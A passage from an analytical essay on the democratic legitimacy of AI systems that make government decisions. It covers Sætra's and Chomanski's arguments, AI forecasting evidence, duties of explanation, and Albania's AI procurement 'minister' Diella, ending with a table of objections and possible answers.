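The evidence that machines improve judgment is also mixed. Chomanski cites two 2019 experiments in which people made more accurate predictions with a machine's advice, but the participants were laypeople, not judges. In one experiment, the advice also raised people's risk estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones. Chomanski sets fairness aside. A literature review he cites found that statistical tools predict better than professionals do, whether or not the professionals have the tool's help. However, in a randomised trial that Kosuke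 Imai and colleagues ran in a Wisconsin court, a risk score did not significantly improve the judge's bail decisions, and following the score alone would have given worse results. The score came from a simple formula, so a modern AI system might do better. For now, Chomanski's case for deferring to machines in court depends on their being superior. He can stipulate this in a story, but courts would have to establish it for each tool.

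Chomanski ends by suggesting that voters have little to lose from opaque software, because most of them don't understand how their government makes decisions anyway. But someone who has always ignored the tax rules may want to read them when she receives an audit letter, and she loses something if there is nothing she can understand.

### The magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra considers a more extreme case, in which a society discovers a box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it produces policies. Rigorous tests show that it does significantly better than human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies, even in retrospect. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

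Sætra's argument that it should, and that a sufficiently good AI system should have the same authority, has three premises:

1. We should evaluate policies by the fundamental moral values of the society in question, and the first purpose of politics is to find those values.
2. We should implement the policies that come out best.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic issues.

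He calls this defence shallow because he must still answer objections to it, and he considers five. The first is that people need full political participation to be satisfied, an idea he takes from Aristotle. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few people take much part in politics now. He also hopes for new kinds of participation. In the WeBuildAI project, people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food, and the result was more efficient and, in their view, fairer.

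The second objection Sætra considers is that people will not see a government as legitimate if they don't participate in it. He answers that everyone would be equally free to debate the society's values and equally excluded from making detailed policy. Danaher's objection is different because it concerns whether a government is legitimate, not whether people think it is. Sætra also mentions Hobbes, for whom a government is legitimate because it provides security. This reply does address legitimacy itself, but it simply rejects Danaher's premise about participation.

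The third objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra thinks this is too broad, since it would rule out even brake assistance in cars. He believes the real worry is who takes responsibility, which is the fifth objection. In response, he suggests making the AI's producers legally liable or setting up a human council to supervise the AI.

Another objection is that AI is not transparent. Sætra would judge the decision box by its results, as politicians already judge economists whose methods they can't follow. Danaher anticipated this reply and said that existing opacity doesn't excuse allowing a more serious form of it. Sætra responds that he is only trying to improve on what we have, and that more efficient government would be desirable if other aspects of political life stayed the same. But they might not, because a politician can cross-examine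 an economist or hire another who disagrees, and nobody can do this with the box.

Sætra's defence requires that humans set the fundamental goals and supervise the system, and that a backup be ready in case it fails. He points out that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour.

The requirement of supervision is hard to reconcile with his answer on transparency. According to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, expert users who don't understand a model's logic can't tell when it is performing badly, and so come to rely on it too much. A supervisory council could still monitor results, but the results of a pension reform may take thirty years to appear. The backup would also need people who still know how to make policy. Officials who have stopped practising may be unable to take over, like the warehouse workers who can't find anything without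 the algorithm.

### Goals and means

Sætra's division of labour assumes that citizens can agree on what they want and leave the rest to the machine. One of his examples shows how difficult this is. He suggests that AI could control traffic lights and speed limits to optimise the flow of traffic while minimising casualties. These aims conflict, since the safest speed limit is very low. Someone has to decide how much delay to accept for each death prevented, and citizens will disagree.

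Even an agreed exchange rate would not be enough. To save the most lives, the system might propose sending lorries through a poor district or banning drivers under 25. Many people would object to these methods even if they shared the goal. They could add a constraint against each one, as Sætra's box allows, but they would often not know they needed it until they saw the proposal. People would then keep arguing about particular policies, whereas Sætra hoped they would debate fundamental values instead.

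Sætra partly sees this. He cites the philosopher Arne Næss on the political nature of technical questions, and he wants the public involved in designing the algorithms. The box could also show a legislature several options with their likely effects and let the legislature choose. This would be a good use of the box, but it would make the box an adviser and leave the legislature in charge.

### Can AI make better policy?

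Sætra admits that his argument fails if AI is not better at policy. His main example in 2020 was an "AI Economist" that designed taxes in a simulated economy. There is now much better evidence about AI's ability to predict events, one of the skills policymakers need.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. The professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually. On another test, ForecastBench, AI has probably caught up with the best human forecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on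 ForecastBench*).

So AI now predicts about as well as the best humans, who predict better than most officials. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that the tests mostly involve simple questions, such as who will win the next election, and that there is less data on long-term changes to a whole society. Policy also requires comparing the effects of different choices. A forecaster can say how likely unemployment is to rise next year and later check whether it did, but a finance minister needs to know how unemployment would differ under two budgets, and she will only see the results of the one she passes. She also has to devise the budgets and get people to comply with them. The forecasting results make Sætra's third premise more plausible than it was in 2020, but they don't establish it.

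### Whose duty is it to explain?

Chomanski and Sætra both weigh opacity against results. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity counts against a government only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards used to judge human governments apply to them with less force. Critics who think rule by algorithm is illegitimate therefore need to find new grounds.

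A minister who closes a hospital and refuses to say why wrongs the patients, because she owes them an explanation. A flood that closes the same hospital may be just as hard to understand, but it breaches no duty. If an algorithm is more like the flood than the minister, its opacity may frustrate people without the algorithm itself wronging them.

Unlike a flood, the algorithm gets its power from a government. Someone decided to put it in charge of hospitals, and that person has duties. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who hold governing power must be able to explain their decision-making, so that reasonably competent members of the community can determine whether they are being governed legitimately. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) extends this responsibility to private firms. It treats firms and public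 agencies that design or use these systems as agents of the public, because they control choices that affect people's rights while outsiders see only the outputs.

This is a good answer to Volkov in the cases Danaher had in mind, where a tax agency or court chooses to use the software and could stop. Neither can escape its duty to explain by handing the decision to software, which has no duties. But the answer may require less than Danaher wanted. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls opacity a legitimacy defect, but it requires a governing framework that gives reasons ordinary people can understand. An agency might meet that requirement by explaining why it adopted the software, how it tests it and who can overrule it, even if individual scores remain unexplained.

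The answer is weaker for AI rule that has lasted a long time. Suppose a legislature gave an AI system authority over hospitals sixty years ago, and everyone who voted for it is dead. The duty to explain would presumably pass to whoever could now switch the system off and chooses not to. If nobody can switch it off, perhaps no one owes the patients an explanation, and Volkov's problem returns. The patients could still make the simpler complaint that they can't get rid of their ruler.

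## Albania's AI minister and the objections of democratic theorists

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system called Diella. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reports that Diella was to manage and award all public contracts, and that Rama promised this would make the process "100% free of corruption". The contracts are worth more than a billion dollars a year. Giving a system this power would be a case of AI rule, because the software would decide which companies the state paid. More than a year later, there is no public sign that Diella has awarded any contracts.

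### The announcement and the practice

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Its promotion to minister had less legal effect than it seemed to. AI World reported that a presidential decree of 12 September 2025 made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Three days later, the president approved a cabinet of sixteen members that did not include Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albania's constitution requires a minister to be a physical person who answers to citizens, and that no Albanian law defines who is accountable for what an AI system does. The decree does not specify who would compensate a company that lost a contract because of the software's mistake.

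Rama then played parliament a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. According to the script, the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes.

The plans have since become more modest. In 2025 Rama said AI would power 95% of the procurement process and the system would be fully operational by the end of 2026, according to Tirfax News. But in a speech published by the Albanian Government, he said "the competent commission" would still make the final decision, using information from Diella, and every step would be open to audit.

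By June 2026 officials had approved the specifications for a new electronic procurement system, according to the European Movement in Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026). They planned to use AI to estimate contract values, draft technical requirements, evaluate bids and handle complaints, among other tasks. On 17 November 2026 the public broadcaster carried a report by Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* ("Minister Diella presents the new model of centralised procurement"). At the launch, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system. According to the official summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, humans will still make the decisions.

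The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by "next autumn", according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. This probably means autumn 2027, because the announcement names a procurement chief who took office only in June 2026 (Faktor.al, *Rama çon drejtor të tenderave njeriun e tij*, 2026).

Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the investigation was still open in August, nobody had yet been indicted, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

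Albania announced a Diella that chooses suppliers itself, but the version it plans would advise a commission of officials, which makes it an algocracy in Danaher's sense. The announced version is the harder test for democratic theory, even though Albania has not built it.

### Reasons the public can assess

Suppose the announced version goes into service, and a bakery in Shkodër bids to supply school meals. Diella gives the bakery 71 points and awards the contract to a larger caterer with 74.

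Even if the scores are accurate, the political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari would ask for the reasons behind them. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (2022), they draw on a theory that sets three conditions for a legitimate administrative decision. The decision must serve the ends of the elected lawmaker, rest on reasons that fit those ends, and make those reasons accessible to the public. Without accessible reasons, citizens can't tell whether an official is carrying out parliament's wishes or her own. They argue that machine learning fails these conditions because it reaches its results by opaque statistical operations. Diella's scores might depend on a correlation between a certain pattern of invoices and late delivery. The correlation could be real and useful, but parliament never decided that invoice patterns should count, and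 perhaps nobody knows that they affected the scores.

Rama's promise of a full audit trail is only a partial answer. The trail could show when each document arrived and whether anyone changed a score afterwards, which would expose much ordinary corruption, but it wouldn't show why the bakery deserved a score of 71.

A better reply is that the law can fix the criteria in advance. If a tender uses a published formula that gives 60 points for price and 40 for delivery times and hygiene inspections, the bakery's owner can check the sum herself. Procurement suits this approach better than most of what governments do. But a published formula doesn't need much AI, and the difficulty returns with criteria that call for judgement, such as the quality of a plan for feeding children with allergies.

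Beckman and his colleagues also think it matters what the software replaces. If officials used to pick caterers in return for bribes and invent reasons afterwards, the public has less to lose than it would in a country where officials gave honest reasons.

### Deferring without a chance to object

The philosopher Cristina Lafont wouldn't be satisfied with published reasons if citizens could do nothing with them. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that people govern themselves only if, on reflection, they can accept the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. Some proposals for improving democracy skip the slow work of convincing citizens and ask them to defer to the majority, to experts, or to a randomly chosen assembly. Lafont accepts that a large society needs some deference, but she objects to blind deference, where people have to go along with a decision they have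 no opportunity to examine and contest. She also doubts that these shortcuts lead to better results, because policies often need the cooperation of people whose minds nobody has tried to change.

Her argument extends to algorithms, because people are asked to defer to them in the same way and they have the added appeal of seeming neutral. One example is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, in which the government used an automated process from 2016 to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The process spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight, so someone who had worked for six months and properly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have been earning all year. The government sent debt notices on this basis and left people to prove them wrong. It later settled a class action for about A$1.2 billion.

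The people affected by robodebt had no part in designing its formula, and many heard of it only when they received a demand for money. The formula takes one sentence to explain, so the trouble was not that it was beyond human understanding. An explanation would have told them what the mistake was without giving them the power to stop it.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin replied to Lafont that deference comes in degrees, and that we should ask how much an arrangement requires. The baker already defers to the laboratory that tests her flour, and no one thinks this makes her less free. A real right of appeal would also make her deference to Diella less blind. Albania has a Public Procurement Commission that hears complaints, but the government plans to use AI to handle complaints as well as to evaluate bids. If the same system scored the bakery's bid and assessed its complaint, an appeal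 would only require the baker to defer to that system again.

### Explanations that create dependence

An explanation can be correct and useful but still leave the baker in a weak position. If the tax agency told the café owner that claiming €4,000 less would have spared her an audit, researchers would call that a counterfactual explanation. The baker might likewise learn that she would have won the contract with €50,000 more in the bank.

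In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk grants that this gives the business owner more power to get what she wants. But it also gives the state more power over her. Like the café owner, she can't question advice that comes without reasons, and if she depends on public contracts, she will probably borrow the money. Hiring another driver might have worked just as well, so whoever decided to tell her about the loan instead has influenced how she runs her business.

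Pamuk's own example has higher stakes. Software that estimates the risk of child abuse could tell parents that they would keep their child if they moved house or had mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

Human officials also tell people what to change, but Pamuk thinks the algorithmic version is worse. Parents can argue with a social worker, whose advice is more likely to make intuitive sense. People who follow an algorithm's advice also reinforce the patterns it relies on, which makes the system harder to reform. For example, if every caterer builds up cash because Diella rewards it, having cash will come to look like a sign of a serious caterer.

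Publishing the model's technical details wouldn't solve this, because few bakers could use them. Pamuk argues that this kind of transparency mostly empowers AI experts from private companies, who become intermediaries accountable to nobody. She proposes a system-level justification instead. The government would explain in ordinary language how the system as a whole distributes benefits and burdens, defend that distribution by standards citizens have settled politically, and make clear who is responsible. In Albania, the government would have to explain why the system favours firms with large reserves, how this affects small ones, and who made the choice.

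Rama offered a little information of this sort at the November launch, when he said that small and medium-sized firms win 93% of Albania's public contracts, compared with 46% in the European Union. These percentages are based on the number of contracts, not their value, and they don't establish what share small firms should win. But a journalist or an opposition politician can argue about them without knowing anything about machine learning.

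A justification of the whole system would not help the baker if Diella had misread her accounts, because a system can treat small firms fairly in general and still be wrong about one of them. She would need an individual explanation to find the error and a right to have someone correct it. Pamuk's argument is a good reason not to replace a public defence of the system with individual explanations, but it isn't a reason to do without those explanations.

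### Officials who can refuse

The legal scholar Michael Livermore is more concerned with what happens inside the government. His essay in The Regulatory Review discusses Albania directly and argues that a liberal state depends on officials who push back. He reserves the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support genuinely human institutions, and calls the result an "algoarchy" once software has removed the places where officials argue and resist. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't prevent an algoarchy if the humans are isolated workers who click "approve" all day.

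Livermore thinks more automation may be defensible in Albania's procurement, because corruption is a recognised problem there and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical job. But he points out that contracts can also help an emerging community gain a place in the political system, or help local officials form alliances that challenge the governing coalition. Software that prevents favouritism may also prevent these political uses of contracts.

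Few people would miss the friction created by an official who holds up a bakery's bid until the owner pays him, but software can move his power to someone else without getting rid of it. A minister who wants a friend's company to win a contract from a human commission needs several people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist. With Diella as announced, he might need only one engineer who could change the scoring. The allegations against AKSHI make this a practical worry.

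Developers already train AI models to refuse some requests, and they could try to make Diella reject any order to alter its scores after the bids are open. But this safeguard would be no check on whoever controls the software if they could remove it, and one they couldn't remove might also block a lawful order from parliament. It is safer to leave refusals to people, as the planned version does on paper. The government could show that the commission is doing its job by publishing how often it rejects Diella's recommendation. If the commission agreed with Diella in all of a thousand tenders, it would probably not be exercising much judgement.

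### The right to hold the power

In the video shown to parliament, Diella's script included the line "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." The philosopher Seth Lazar's work suggests that citizens should judge both. He holds that people who govern through algorithms must show that they use their power in the right way and that they are the right people to have it.

Suppose a foreign company secretly took control of Diella, then awarded every contract fairly and explained each decision perfectly. The baker would have no complaint about how it treated her bid, but Albanians would still have grounds to object, because they never gave the company the right to decide how to spend their money. Estlund's question to the experts, "what makes you boss?", applies to the company too.

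If an algorithm has no duties of its own, as Volkov suggests, the question must be put to the people and organizations behind it. In Albania these include Rama, AKSHI and Microsoft, which Rama named as a partner in developing the system.

The government can reply that parliament has already given its approval, through a law that has allowed the use of AI in procurement procedures since March 2024, eighteen months before Rama's announcement. But Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, argues that the country's ambitions have outpaced its legal, institutional and technical foundations. At the June meeting she pointed out that the law does not specify the type of technology, the method or the institutions responsible. Members of parliament who voted for it can hardly have agreed to let software choose the state's suppliers. Parliament could fix this gap fairly easily by debating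 and passing a law that specifies exactly what Diella may decide.

### Is an AI like an unelected agency?

Such a law would give defenders of AI rule their best reply to these objections. Parliaments already delegate much power to unelected officials. A central bank, for example, sets interest rates with the help of models that most voters can't follow. Many democrats accept this because parliament created the bank, gave it a goal, and can change the law if the bank does badly. Parliament could authorise Diella in the same way and revoke its authority if the results were disappointing.

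This is a good answer to anyone who thinks delegation is undemocratic in itself, and it largely answers who has the right to decide. But agencies have other features that make delegation tolerable, and an AI may lack them. A parliamentary committee can ask the governor of a central bank why rates went up. Her colleagues can vote against her, and the Bank of England publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee voted. Diella has no colleagues who could dissent. Some democrats also think agencies already have too much power, so the comparison wouldn't reassure them.

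The reply therefore depends heavily on parliament's power to revoke Diella's authority. A clause granting that power would not be enough, because parliament would also need a way to find out that the system was doing badly, and the evidence couldn't come only from the system. A panel of officials could, for example, score one tender in twenty without seeing Diella's results.

Whoever can revoke Diella's authority must be willing to do it. The decree makes Rama responsible for Diella, but a prime minister whose allies were winning the contracts would have little reason to switch it off, and a parliamentary majority loyal to him might not either. A court or an independent auditor would need the power to suspend the system, and the opposition should be able to force a vote on it.

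Someone would then have to take over the work, as Sætra recognised when he asked for a backup. Albania had 904 certified procurement officials in June 2026, but they would have to stay in practice, and they have fewer places to do so now that the government has moved procurement from the ministries and main agencies into a single purchasing body. The state would also have to own the data and documentation, or the software supplier could make leaving too expensive. Finally, the software must not control the computers or passwords that officials need to shut it down.

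A twenty-year road concession signed on a Friday could still bind the state if parliament withdrew Diella's authority the following Monday. A waiting period for the largest contracts would help. Parliament could also let Diella's authority expire every two years unless members voted to renew it. Supporters would then have to make their case at each renewal, whereas an ordinary law would stay in force until critics found a majority to end it.

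Even a power of revocation that met all these conditions would do little for the baker. No parliament will dismantle a national system over one school-meals contract, so she would still need reasons for the decision and a fair appeal.

The table shows which objections a government could answer by improving its system or its laws. A government can't answer any of them through better performance alone, although on a mixed view of legitimacy like Danaher's, better performance could still outweigh them.

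| Objection | Would full explanation answer it? | Would better performance answer it? | Would democratic authorisation answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Yes, if it gives reasons that the public can assess | No | Partly: parliament can set the criteria, but each decision still needs reasons |
| Deference | No, unless people can also contest the decision | No | Partly, if public debate comes first and appeals remain open |
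| Dependence | Partly: people also need a public justification of the whole system | No | Partly: it lets citizens set the standards |
| Lost friction | No | No, and it makes further automation harder to resist | Only if the law keeps officials who can refuse |
| Authority | No | No | Yes, if the law is specific and revocation works in practice |
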